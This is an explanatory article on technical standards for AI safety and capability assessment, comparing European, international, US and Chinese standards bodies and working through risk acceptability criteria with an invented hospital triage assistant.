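# Technical standards for AI safety and for assessing AI capabilities

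## What technical standards are and how safety differs from capability

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets requirements or guidance for a product, process or test. Standards specify the size of paper and the shape of electrical plugs, and standards bodies now write them for artificial intelligence (AI). AI safety standards cover how a company identifies the ways its product could hurt someone, reduces the danger and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Capability assessment standards cover how a tester establishes what an AI model or system can do. Someone who sells, buys or inspects an AI product usually needs both kinds, because a claim that the product is safe rests partly on tests of what it does.

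### How binding the documents are

Standards are voluntary by default. Article 2 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the EU's basic law on standards, defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised body adopts for repeated or continuous use and "with which compliance is not compulsory". Standards bodies cannot legislate, so a standard becomes binding only through something else, such as a law or a contract. A standard can become mandatory when legislators refer to it directly in a law, as the EESC (2026), an EU advisory committee, noted in its highlights of a March hearing. If a hospital writes a standard into its purchase contract, the supplier has to follow it.

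Under the EU regulation, an international standard comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) or the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). ISO also publishes documents that look much like standards but carry less weight. In the guide to its publications, ISO describes a Technical Specification as a document for work still in development, or for a subject on which immediate agreement on a full standard is impossible. People can use it at once, and ISO collects their feedback. A Technical Report only provides information, such as survey data, experimental results or an account of the state of the art. Because it sets no requirements, a vendor's claim to comply with it is meaningless. The EU regulation uses "technical specification" more broadly than ISO does, for any document that prescribes technical requirements,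 including full standards.

Government agencies write their own guidelines. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted one on running benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, and accepted comments until 31 March 2026. NIST's call for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, states that the aim is voluntary adoption. An international network of government AI institutes issued similar guidance on 24 July 2026. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes that guidance as help for outside evaluators. Guidelines like these are not binding, but a customer can write them into a contract, as with a standard.

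Of the voluntary documents, a harmonised standard has the most legal weight. It is a European standard that the European Commission has requested to support an EU law, in this case the AI Act of 2024. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the AI standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. The Commission then checks the finished text against the law and, if the text complies, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From that point, a product that meets the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means it counts as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers. According to the Commission, public authorities bear the burden of disproving this.

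CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of the first of these standards, EN 18286, which covers quality management for companies that provide AI systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after a Commission decision appeared in the Official Journal. A company that followed it in August did not yet have a presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that also covers the management of AI in an organisation, does not give that presumption either. The Commission found its goals and definitions out of line with the AI Act and asked for a new text. The Commission has also endorsed a code of practice for general-purpose models, which, like the standards, is voluntary, but it brings no presumption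 of conformity.

These rules may change, because in October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the one from 2012. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards and slow adaptation to software among the reasons. Speed is also a major reason. The Commission wants to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026), though four years is still a long time in AI.

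### Harm, risk and safety

A hypothetical company sells an assistant for hospital triage, which means sorting patients by how quickly they need care. A nurse in an emergency department types a short note on each adult who arrives, with the complaint, pulse and blood pressure. The assistant processes the note and marks the patient "urgent" or "not urgent", and the nurse can overrule it. The company pays for access to a general-purpose language model rather than training its own, and has added instructions, a link to the patient records and a screen for the nurse.

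Two European drafts of May 2026 supply most of the vocabulary for discussing what could go wrong. They are CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), numbered prEN 18228, and the first part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, numbered prEN 18229-1, which covers keeping logs. "pr" marks a draft, so the wording can still change. Public enquiry on the German edition of the risk management text, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), did not close until 11 November 2026.

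Under these drafts, harm means that one or more people are hurt, that their health suffers, or that something interferes with their fundamental rights. Damage to property or the environment counts only where it can lead to one of those. So if the assistant makes patients who speak the local language badly wait longer than others with the same symptoms, that could be a harm even if they all recover. A hazard is a "potential source of harm", here a wrong "not urgent" label. A hazardous situation arises when someone is exposed to the hazard, for example when a man with a heart attack is labelled "not urgent" and sits in the waiting room.

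Risk has two components in the risk management draft, the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Some invented numbers show how the probability comes about. Of 100,000 adults who arrive, 10,000 need urgent care. The assistant wrongly marks 2 per cent of those 10,000 as not urgent, which makes 200 people. Nurses notice three in four of the mistakes, so 50 people wait too long, and one in ten of them comes to serious harm:

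10,000 × 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 5

The probability of serious harm is therefore 5 in 100,000 arrivals. A full analysis would repeat the calculation for lesser harms, such as an hour of avoidable pain, which are more frequent.

Product safety standards understand safety as the absence of unacceptable risk, according to a note in the logging draft, so that number does not have to be zero. (The note also gives a looser meaning for the draft's own purposes, protection from harm when people use the system.) Someone must therefore decide how much risk is acceptable by setting risk acceptability criteria, the limits fixed in advance against which a company judges the risk that remains. Suppose the seller of the assistant has set its limit at 10 cases of serious harm in 100,000 arrivals, again an invented number. If five people come to serious harm in those 100,000 arrivals, the assistant is still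 safe in the sense of the product safety standards.

The seller chose the limit of 10 itself, as the risk management draft allows. The draft's scope clause requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not set an acceptable level. This is a requirement on a process, meaning that the company has to do certain things in a certain way and keep records of them. EN 18286 also sets requirements on a process, since it deals with how an organisation manages quality. A requirement on a result would be, for example, "the assistant shall mark no more than 2 per cent of urgent patients as not urgent", which a tester could check without seeing the company's files.

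Clause 5.2.1 of the logging draft comes closer to that. The AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life cycle, and an inspector can look for this in the product. But this is a requirement for a feature, and a system with excellent logs can still be bad at triage. A competitor with a limit of 50 could also meet the risk management requirements if it followed the required process in setting that limit. Conformity with a process requirement is good evidence that a company managed risk in an orderly way, but much weaker evidence of how large the risk is.

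### Performance and capability

Both drafts use the AI Act's definition of performance, the "ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose". The intended purpose is the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales materials determine it. If the triage company's brochure shows a child in the waiting room, the company may have widened the purpose against which its product will be judged. Under this definition, a system has performance only in relation to an intended purpose, and a note in the risk management draft adds that evaluation takes place in the context of use.

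Providers must set risk criteria for a system's intended purpose and for reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside that purpose that can be expected from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a tired nurse who enters a telephone caller's symptoms into the triage assistant is misusing it in a way the company should have foreseen. An assistant could therefore perform very well at its intended purpose and still carry an unacceptable risk from uses that its performance figures didn't cover.

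Capability is harder to define. The logging draft does not list it among its defined terms, and usage elsewhere varies. In the glossary for a set of tests on AI applications, NIST (2025) uses the word for an application's expected functionality, which is close to performance. People who test general-purpose models usually mean something wider, which is what a model can do when given suitable prompts, tools and time, whatever its intended purpose. They adjust the prompts and tools until the test shows what the model can do, a practice they call capability elicitation. The wider meaning is more useful because it covers something that "performance" leaves out.

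The model inside the triage assistant can presumably write computer code and translate letters. These capabilities contribute nothing to the assistant's performance, though some unneeded capabilities could affect its risk. The assistant may also perform badly even if the model knows enough medicine to pass an examination, for example because the nurses' notes are full of the hospital's own abbreviations.

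That example depends on the distinction between a model and a system. A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. A system is the application that people use, which includes the model. In the triage case, the system is the model plus the instructions, the records link and the screen. Much evaluation research has concentrated on models, although users encounter both the features and the risks through systems. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) sets out to address this mismatch. Members of the international network agree that evaluators should test systems, but the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the network's coordinator in 2026, describes how to do it as an open question.

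EU law makes a similar distinction. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The division between system safety and model capability is only approximate, because a whole system's capabilities can also be tested, and a model that could help someone build a weapon is dangerous before anyone has built an application on it. But it roughly holds for a product like the triage assistant, since buying a model with known capabilities does not make the company's own product safe.

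### Four versions of the triage assistant

Four versions of the assistant show how widely capability and safety can differ when the limit is 10 cases of serious harm per 100,000 arrivals. "Capable" here means good at using a nurse's note to tell urgent patients from non-urgent ones. All the numbers are invented.

| Version | Share of urgent patients marked "not urgent" | How the hospital uses the label | Cases of serious harm from wrong labels, per 100,000 arrivals |
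|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and safe | 2% | A nurse checks every label | 5 |
| Capable and unsafe | 2% | The label alone decides who waits | 20 |
| Incapable and unsafe | 30% | A nurse checks every label | 75 |
| Incapable and harmless | 30% | Silent trial; nobody sees the label | 0 |

The two capable versions use the same model and make the same mistakes. The unsafe one lacks only the nurse's check, so testing the model alone would not reveal the difference. A hospital might even drop the check because the assistant does so well, in which case high capability would have contributed to the danger.

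The figure of 75 holds only if nurses still catch three in four mistakes when there are 3,000 to catch instead of 200. They might catch a larger share because they have learned to distrust the screen, or a smaller share because the department is busy.

In the silent trial, the assistant labels every patient and stores the labels for later study, while the nurses do triage as they always have. Even bad labels harm nobody, though the company still has to protect the patients' data. This version is harmless, but calling it "safe" would be generous because it does not do the job the hospital bought it for. Once the hospital switches on the screen and has nurses check the labels, the product becomes the incapable and unsafe version.

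### What a safety judgement takes from measurement

The verdicts in the table depend on three rates: how often the assistant mislabels an urgent patient, how often a nurse notices, and how often a long wait ends in serious harm. Running the assistant on old patient notes can measure the first, but the second requires observing nurses as they work with the assistant, and the third requires records of what happened to patients. A capability test therefore supplies only one of the three rates needed for a safety judgement, and a 50% error in that rate produces a 50% error in the result.

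A measurement also needs a purpose. A program that marks every patient "not urgent" without reading the note would be right 90 per cent of the time, because 90,000 of the 100,000 arrivals are not urgent, but it would miss every patient who needs urgent care. Whether 90 per cent is a good score depends on what the label is for and which mistakes matter. The risk management draft uses the term "test objective" for the reason behind a test, and its definition of a test plan begins with the objectives that the test should achieve.

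## Finding out which body covers safety and which covers capability

The company that sells the triage assistant needs guidance on setting a limit for serious harm and on measuring how often the assistant mislabels an urgent patient. Most bodies that write AI standards work on both, so the company will not find a separate body for each task. Few bodies sort their documents under "safety" and "capability", and people who call an organisation a safety body or a measurement body are usually summarising what its documents cover. In a few cases the division is official, because the body has assigned the work to separate groups or listed it under separate headings.

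### SC 42, the international committee

ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Its scope is standardisation "in the area of Artificial Intelligence" (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024), and its programme ranges from vocabulary and data to trustworthiness, testing and ethics. The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat.

SC 42 has five working groups of its own and several that it shares with other committees. Working Group 3 deals with trustworthiness, which includes both safety and measurement. In 2020 SC 42 assigned it a project on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. That year it also assigned the group a project on a quality model for AI systems, which concerns the characteristics a tester might measure.

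The joint groups come closer to an official division. Joint Working Group 2 works on testing with SC 7, the committee for software and systems engineering. Joint Working Group 4 works on functional safety with IEC's SC 65A, a committee for industrial control systems. The two groups have different conveners, but both report to SC 42. Other joint groups cover language technology, conformity assessment (the procedure that shows whether a product meets requirements) and health informatics. The triage company should also follow the health informatics group.

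ISO's list of SC 42 projects has no column for safety or capability, so sorting the documents means relying on their titles. On the safety side, SC 42 has published guidance on risk management (ISO/IEC 23894) and a Technical Report on functional safety (TR 5469). A three-part Technical Specification on functional safety (22440) and guidance on the risks of generative AI are at the committee draft stage.

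When SC 42 approved the first functional safety project, it named three arrangements. AI can be part of a safety function, a conventional safety function can guard equipment that AI controls, or engineers can use AI to design safety functions. Something like the second would suit the triage assistant. The company could add a fixed rule that marks every patient with a pulse above 130 (an invented figure) as urgent, whatever the language model outputs. The company would have to wait for the first part of 22440 to claim compliance with a functional safety document, because TR 5469 is only a Technical Report.

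ISO/IEC 4213 is the most relevant document on measurement for the triage company. The published version covers classification, which the assistant does when it marks patients "urgent" or "not urgent". A revision at the enquiry stage adds other tasks, such as recommendation. SC 42 is also drafting evaluation methods for language processing and an overview of benchmarking.

Standards cannot always be sorted into safety and measurement by title, as the 42119 series on testing shows. Part 7 will cover red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It fits both categories because red teaming is a measurement method with a safety purpose. Part 8 will cover the quality of text from generative systems. Both parts are at an early stage.

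Only one document on the list, ISO/IEC 42102, has the word "capabilities" in its title. It is a draft framework for describing what AI systems can do and the methods they use. SC 42 originally called it a taxonomy, which suggests it is more for describing systems than for testing them. Someone who wants to test a general-purpose model for dangerous capabilities will therefore find little in SC 42's work so far.

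### JTC 21, the European committee

CEN and CENELEC's committee, JTC 21, writes standards ordered by the European Commission. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation for member states, lists five foundational standards, which cover a trustworthiness framework, risk management, quality management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. Further standards on datasets, bias and computer vision supplement them.

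Judging by the titles, none of the five is mainly about measurement. The trustworthiness framework has a part on accuracy and robustness, and the computer vision standard concerns evaluation methods, but these are a small share of the programme. The imbalance follows from the Commission's request, which supports the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, not its rules for general-purpose models.

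The first deadline for the European standards was April 2025. The Commission moved it to August 2026, and the first standard, on quality management, arrived in July 2026. JTC 21 gave three reasons for the delay: the subject is technically complex, participants from more than 20 countries have to agree, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard.

European and international documents can overlap. SC 42 and JTC 21 both have a text on logging, for example, so a company that sells in Europe should check which one the Commission intends to cite. The two committees cooperate under the Vienna Agreement, which lets ISO and CEN develop a standard jointly.

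### NIST and the centre with three names

The United States has the clearest official division, but it is between "capability evaluations" and "national security evaluations" rather than between capability and safety. NIST (2026) listed the two under separate headings in a briefing of 27 March 2026. The capability evaluations are automated tests of software engineering, general reasoning and mathematics. The national security evaluations test for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities that could be used for harmful as well as peaceful purposes. Both measure what a model can do, but they differ in subject and in who uses the results. For the national security work, NIST's centre for AI testing chairs a task force that includes the National Security Agency and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security.

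The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans for the change in June 2025. The centre stayed inside NIST, which described it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI (NIST, 2025). It kept testing for dangerous capabilities after "safety" was dropped from its name.

The second change came from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that SI has the same legal definition that AI already had, and that old rules, contracts and grants are exempt. NIST edited its topic page on AI the next day, and the page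 is now titled *Super intelligence*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The centre's tasks barely changed when it was renamed from CAISI to CAISSI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's statement on CAISI and the centre's current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are almost identical on foreign systems, cooperation with other agencies and international standards, except that the web page replaces "AI" with "SI". According to the page, the centre runs unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security and concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons.

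The new term is mostly a nuisance for someone looking for a document. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more able than any human, and some experts call the government's use of the term more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). But a NIST guideline on "SI systems" can apply to something as ordinary as the triage assistant. A search for NIST documents has to include both the old and new terms.

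NIST's best-known safety document is its AI Risk Management Framework. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for comment. The framework's four functions are govern, map, measure and manage, so NIST officially treats measurement as part of risk management. Other parts of the agency also work on harm. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), from its cybersecurity programme, announced a report on incidents, including harm from misuse and malfunction, and CAISSI has published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation.

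For measurement, the centre wrote the draft guideline on benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2. In November it added a draft on uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a task. That draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February 2027. NIST also writes "zero drafts", which it plans to offer to standards bodies as starting points. One of the first two is about testing. A voluntary American guideline could become part of an international standard this way.

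### The international network after its change of name

Government institutes from nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety and suggest ways to reduce harm.

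The launch produced both kinds of work. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) called for assessments that are actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. To make assessments actionable, it suggested estimating risk against tolerance levels or thresholds, which institutions can define in advance. This resembles the risk acceptability criteria in the European draft. The members had also completed a joint testing exercise, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch.

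Some outsiders wanted the network to do more safety work. Shortly before the launch, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) urged members to seek consensus on safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies set out how they will handle severe risks.

In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the same members. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a press release from the UK's technology ministry (DSIT), presented the change as reflecting the network's evolving priorities.

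The two main documents since then are about how to test. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) lists points of agreement such as clear objectives, repeatable methods and separate reporting of each evaluation. It leaves open whether evaluators should use "risk models" (theories of how what they measure could lead to real harm). In 2024 the network asked for assessments to connect to a broad range of real-world harms.

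The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, is narrower still and mostly covers capability evaluations. It leaves out safeguard tests, uplift studies, evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. A note cites the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which requires evaluations to be demonstrably valid and reproducible. So some EU rules on capability tests come from the code rather than from JTC 21.

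The network's output moved from risk towards measurement, but the new name probably did not cause this. According to the press release, the name followed a change of priorities. The members had also been running tests together from the start. The earlier safety work was limited to a short statement of principles that left each member free to apply its own risk assessments. The network may return to some of the omitted subjects, but UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) identifies AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, as the next priority.

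### China, IEEE, ITU and MLCommons

China divides the work between national committees by field. TC260 handles cybersecurity and wrote GB/T 45654-2025, which sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. TC28 handles information technology and covers the evaluation of large models in GB/T 45288.2-2025. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a document with "security" in its English title may be about harmful output. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, while "GB" alone marks a mandatory one. China also takes part in SC 42 and, as of November 2024, led its working group on computational approaches.

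IEEE (a professional association of engineers), ITU (the United Nations telecommunications agency) and MLCommons (an industry consortium that runs benchmarks) have what ISO calls category A liaison with SC 42. This lets them contribute to the committee's work but not vote.

IEEE 7009-2024 covers the fail-safe design of autonomous systems, which should end up in a safe state when something breaks. IEEE 3129-2023 covers robustness tests for image recognition. ITU's Study Group 17 handles security, and ITU Recommendation F.748.44 covers benchmarks for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies build products on.

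MLCommons is hard to classify as a safety or a capability body. Its AILuminate benchmark measures how often a chatbot gives hazardous answers, which matters for safety. Its older benchmark, MLPerf, measures how fast hardware and software train or run a model, so a high score is no evidence that the model is good at a task such as triage.

### The documents by body

The two middle columns sort documents by title and scope. The bodies themselves do not use these headings.

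| Body | Safety documents | Capability or performance documents | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | ISO/IEC 23894 (risk management); TR 5469 and draft 22440 (functional safety) | ISO/IEC 4213 (classification); 42119 series (testing) | Voluntary |
| JTC 21 | prEN 18228 (risk management); prEN 18229-1 (logging); EN 18286 (quality management) | Accuracy part of the trustworthiness framework; computer vision standard | Voluntary; presumption of conformity once cited in the Official Journal |
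| NIST | AI Risk Management Framework 1.0; draft SI framework 2.0 | Drafts AI 800-2 (benchmarks) and SP 2400-801 (uplift) | Voluntary guidelines |
| International network | 2024 statement on risk assessment | 2026 guidance on automated evaluation | Not binding |
| China's TC260 and TC28 | GB/T 45654-2025 (generative AI services) | GB/T 45288.2-2025 (large models) | Recommended standards |
| IEEE | 7009-2024 (fail-safe design) | 3129-2023 (image recognition) | Voluntary |
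| ITU | Security work in Study Group 17 | F.748.44 (foundation models) | Voluntary unless a country adopts it in law |
| MLCommons | AILuminate (hazardous answers) | MLPerf (speed) | Voluntary benchmarks |

The triage company could start its search with EN 18286, ISO/IEC 4213, and the two European drafts on risk management and logging. The NIST and network guidance would matter more to the supplier of the language model.

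### Whether to keep the two kinds of work apart

One argument for separate groups is that safety and capability work need different expertise. Functional safety engineers know how control systems fail, while people who run benchmarks need statistics and software skills. Through its joint groups with SC 65A and SC 7, SC 42 can draw on each kind of expert from the committee that already has them.

Speed is another argument for developing test methods separately, because they become outdated quickly and should not have to wait for a negotiation about acceptable risk. The network went from a list of agreed points in February 2026 to a guidance document in July, while JTC 21 took more than three years after the Commission's first request to produce its first standard. However, the two bodies follow very different procedures, which may explain most of the gap. The difference is smaller within SC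 42, where one meeting in April 2023 approved the overview of benchmarking and agreed to put the functional safety requirements to a ballot. The overview is further along, but ISO lists neither as published.

The political argument seems stronger. Governments can agree on how to run a test while disagreeing about how much risk to accept. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. CAISI's tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A network that tried to set common risk limits would have had trouble keeping both the US and the EU as members.

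Measurement is political too, because someone has to choose what to measure, even if a separate committee does the measuring. For example, the briefing that lists CAISI's capability evaluations also lists evaluations of Chinese models for Communist Party narratives.

The main argument against separation is that it leaves some subjects without a clearly responsible body. Researchers at Princeton University argued in a comment on NIST's draft benchmark guideline that benchmarks focus almost exclusively on capability, meaning accuracy, and neglect reliability. A triage assistant could label the same note differently on Monday and Tuesday and still have a good average score. SC 42's project on reliability assessment is only a working draft. The network's guidance had a similar gap on uplift, which NIST began to fill four months later.

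Separate groups also develop conflicting terms. NIST AI 800-2 uses "performance optimisation" for what the network calls "capability elicitation", which is changing the conditions of a test. In the European drafts, performance means the ability to achieve an intended purpose, so a European reader could easily take NIST's phrase to mean improving the product.

For the triage company, the most serious gap is between the capability documents and the safety documents. ISO/IEC 4213 can help it find that the assistant mislabels 2 per cent of urgent patients, but the European risk management draft calls for the probability of harm. To calculate that probability from the error rate, the company also needs to know how often nurses correct the errors and how often the remaining errors cause harm. The closest title on ISO's list is ISO/IEC 42105, a final draft of guidance on human oversight, and the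 network's guidance excludes the interpretation of results.

Separate committees are still reasonable, given the differences in expertise and politics, but they should share a vocabulary, and one of them should work out how to estimate risk from test results. Until one does, the company has to do this itself and defend its method to whoever checks the product.

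## Managing risk and setting the level of risk that is acceptable

To judge whether its product is safe, the triage company has to turn an error rate into a probability of harm and decide whether that probability is low enough. The closest thing it has to instructions is the European draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, which CEN-CENELEC began in April 2024. The draft supports the AI Act, which covers the company because it lists emergency triage systems among its high-risk uses. The assistant is probably also a medical device under EU law, and the draft's introduction says that other standards or regulations can require specific methods for particular systems.

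That overlap should cause less trouble than it might, because the draft resembles ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. The draft takes its definition of a risk management file from ISO 14971 and follows much the same order of steps.

### The criteria come first

Clause 4 of the draft covers risk acceptability criteria, before later clauses cover analysing the system. Management sets a policy for choosing the criteria, and the company then sets them. It needs one set for the residual risk from each hazard, meaning the risk that remains after the company has added controls, and another for the overall residual risk from all hazards. The order matters because a company that tests first can then pick a limit that its product already meets.

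The criteria have to be objective. CEN-CENELEC defines objective evidence as "data supporting the existence or verity of something", and an annex to the draft covers such evidence in relation to the criteria. For the triage company, hospital records are the obvious source. Suppose they show that when nurses do triage without software, 12 in every 100,000 people who arrive come to serious harm because they waited too long (an invented figure, like all the triage numbers here). Company policy requires the product to do better than current practice, so the company sets its limit at 10 in 100,000. An inspector can then check the reason for that limit, for example by asking whether those hospitals were typical.

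Providers also have to take into account the generally acknowledged state of the art, which a note in the draft explains as currently accepted good practice, not the latest experimental research. If most hospitals already keep cases down to 6 with a good paper protocol, a limit of 10 is hard to justify.

A separate annex discusses how to set criteria for interference with fundamental rights, where counting cases works less well. The company could require the assistant to do as well for patients who speak the local language badly as for fluent speakers, but someone still has to decide how large a difference is tolerable.

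### Whether the standard should set the level

Medical device makers have worked under ISO 14971 for years. Like the European draft, it requires objective criteria but lets the company decide what level of risk is acceptable.

The main reason for leaving the acceptable level of risk open is that uses differ too much for a single limit. The AI Act's high-risk uses include triage, recruitment, exam grading and border control. A limit on serious injuries per 100,000 patient arrivals is no use for software that ranks job applicants, where the main harm is discrimination. Even within triage, a limit that suits a city hospital could keep a mediocre but useful tool out of a field clinic that has no nurse to spare. A technical committee also has a weak claim to decide how many injuries a society should accept.

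The objection is that a lax provider, such as the competitor with a limit of 50, can conform. Its product could gain the presumption of conformity once the Commission cites the finished standard. A hospital choosing between the two products could not tell from their conformity which one injures fewer patients.

A standard can set a number for acceptable risk in a single use of AI, even though AI systems vary too much for one number to suit them all. ISO 15197, the standard for blood glucose meters that patients use at home, requires 95 per cent of readings to fall within a fixed margin of the laboratory value. A committee could set a similar requirement for triage software if its members agreed on a test.

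The lax competitor has less freedom than the objection assumes. It would need evidence for a limit of 50, which is hard to find if nurses alone cause 12 cases. The AI Act also requires providers to reduce risk through design as far as technically feasible, so a company can't stop at 50 when a safer design is feasible. But the competitor could take its records from the worst hospital it can find, or count only deaths as serious harm. Because the standard sets no number, an authority would have to contest those choices one at a time.

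Leaving the number out of a general standard therefore seems right. The problem is that no second document, specific to triage, supplies it. Until one does, a hospital can write its own limit into the purchase contract.

### From intended purpose to an estimate

Risk analysis starts with the intended purpose, which here is sorting adults who arrive at an emergency department, using a note typed by a nurse. It then considers foreseeable misuse, which can be intentional or unintentional, according to a note in the draft. The company should expect that a tired nurse might mistakenly enter a telephone caller's symptoms, or that a nurse might deliberately type "chest pain" for a friend with a sprained ankle.

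The company then lists the characteristics of the system that affect risk. For example, the language model's supplier can update it, and the nurses' notes are short and full of abbreviations.

The next step is to identify hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations. A risk scenario is roughly the chain of events that leads from a hazard to someone's exposure to it. For instance, a man having a heart attack tells the nurse he has indigestion. The nurse types "indigestion, pulse 88", the assistant marks him "not urgent", and the nurse accepts the label because the department is full. He then waits three hours. Writing out the chain is useful because the company might be able to interrupt it at any step.

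Besides wrong "not urgent" labels, the list of hazards includes wrong "urgent" labels, which can fill the treatment rooms with people who could have waited, and a screen that freezes on a busy evening.

For each hazard, the company estimates how severe the harm would be and how often it would happen. Take ten urgent patients who wait too long. In the invented records, one of them comes to serious harm (death or lasting injury), six suffer minor harm such as avoidable pain, and three are unaffected. The company doesn't yet know how often the assistant will miss an urgent patient, since the 2 per cent in the earlier examples was only an assumption. If *m* is the share of urgent patients whom the assistant marks "not urgent", and nurses notice three in four of those mistakes, the number of people who come to serious harm per 100,000 arrivals is:

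10,000 × *m* × 0.25 × 0.10 = 250*m*

Risk evaluation compares this estimate with the criterion. With a limit of 10, *m* can be at most 0.04, so the assistant would have to catch at least 96 per cent of urgent patients. Suppose early trials suggest that it will fall short of that.

### Controls and the 90 per cent criterion

The draft sets out a hierarchy of risk controls in the order given by the AI Act. Providers first eliminate or reduce risks through design, then add protective measures for the risks they could not eliminate, and then give users information and, where appropriate, training. It makes sense for information to come last, since busy users may forget it.

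The triage company changes the design in two ways. It adds the fixed rule that marks anyone with a pulse above 130 as urgent, and it lets the assistant answer "unsure", which the screen treats as urgent. As a protective measure, a second nurse looks at every "not urgent" patient within 30 minutes. In the instructions, the company tells nurses not to use the assistant for telephone calls.

The company has to verify that its controls work as well as put them in place. Suppose a trial shows that, with the second look, nurses notice nine in ten mistakes in time instead of three in four. The calculation becomes:

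10,000 × *m* × 0.10 × 0.10 = 100*m*

The limit of 10 now allows *m* to be as high as 0.10, so the company sets the criterion that the assistant must catch at least 90 per cent of urgent patients. If it catches exactly 90 per cent, it mislabels 1,000 people in 100,000 arrivals, and the nurses notice 900 of them. The other 100 wait too long, and 10 of those suffer serious harm and 60 suffer minor harm. The company would check the 60 against a separate limit for minor harm.

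The criterion dropped from 96 to 90 per cent only because the nurses' second look catches more of the assistant's mistakes. Paying for a second look may be cheaper than improving the assistant, so the company should be ready to show that it had already done what was feasible through design. The 90 per cent criterion is valid only if the nurses keep taking the second look. If they skip it on busy nights and again notice only three in four mistakes, an assistant that catches 90 per cent of urgent patients leads to 25 cases of serious harm instead of 10.

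A test covers only a sample of patients, so an assistant that is slightly too weak could catch 90 per cent of the urgent ones by luck. The company therefore requires the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval to be at least 90 per cent. If the test were repeated many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. An assistant that caught 910 of 1,000 urgent patients would fail, because its interval would run from about 89 to 93 per cent. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand, and this criterion includes both.

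The interval allows for chance in which patients were tested, but not for mistakes in the other two rates. If nurses notice 85 per cent of the errors instead of 90, an assistant exactly at the criterion leads to 15 cases of serious harm, however many patients the company tested.

An average can also hide poor results for a small group. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 urgent patients speak the local language badly. The assistant could catch only 70 per cent of them and 91 per cent of everyone else, and still catch about 90 per cent overall. The company should apply the 90 per cent criterion to that group separately, which means finding enough of those patients for the test.

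### Overall risk, review and information after release

After controlling each hazard, the company evaluates the overall residual risk. Suppose missed urgent patients account for up to 10 cases of serious harm per 100,000 arrivals, crowding from wrong "urgent" labels for 3, and outages for 1. The total of 14 is within the company's overall limit of 15. Adding the figures assumes the hazards do not make each other worse, which is doubtful because an outage on a crowded evening probably hurts more people than one on a quiet morning. The company also cannot add discrimination to a count of injuries.

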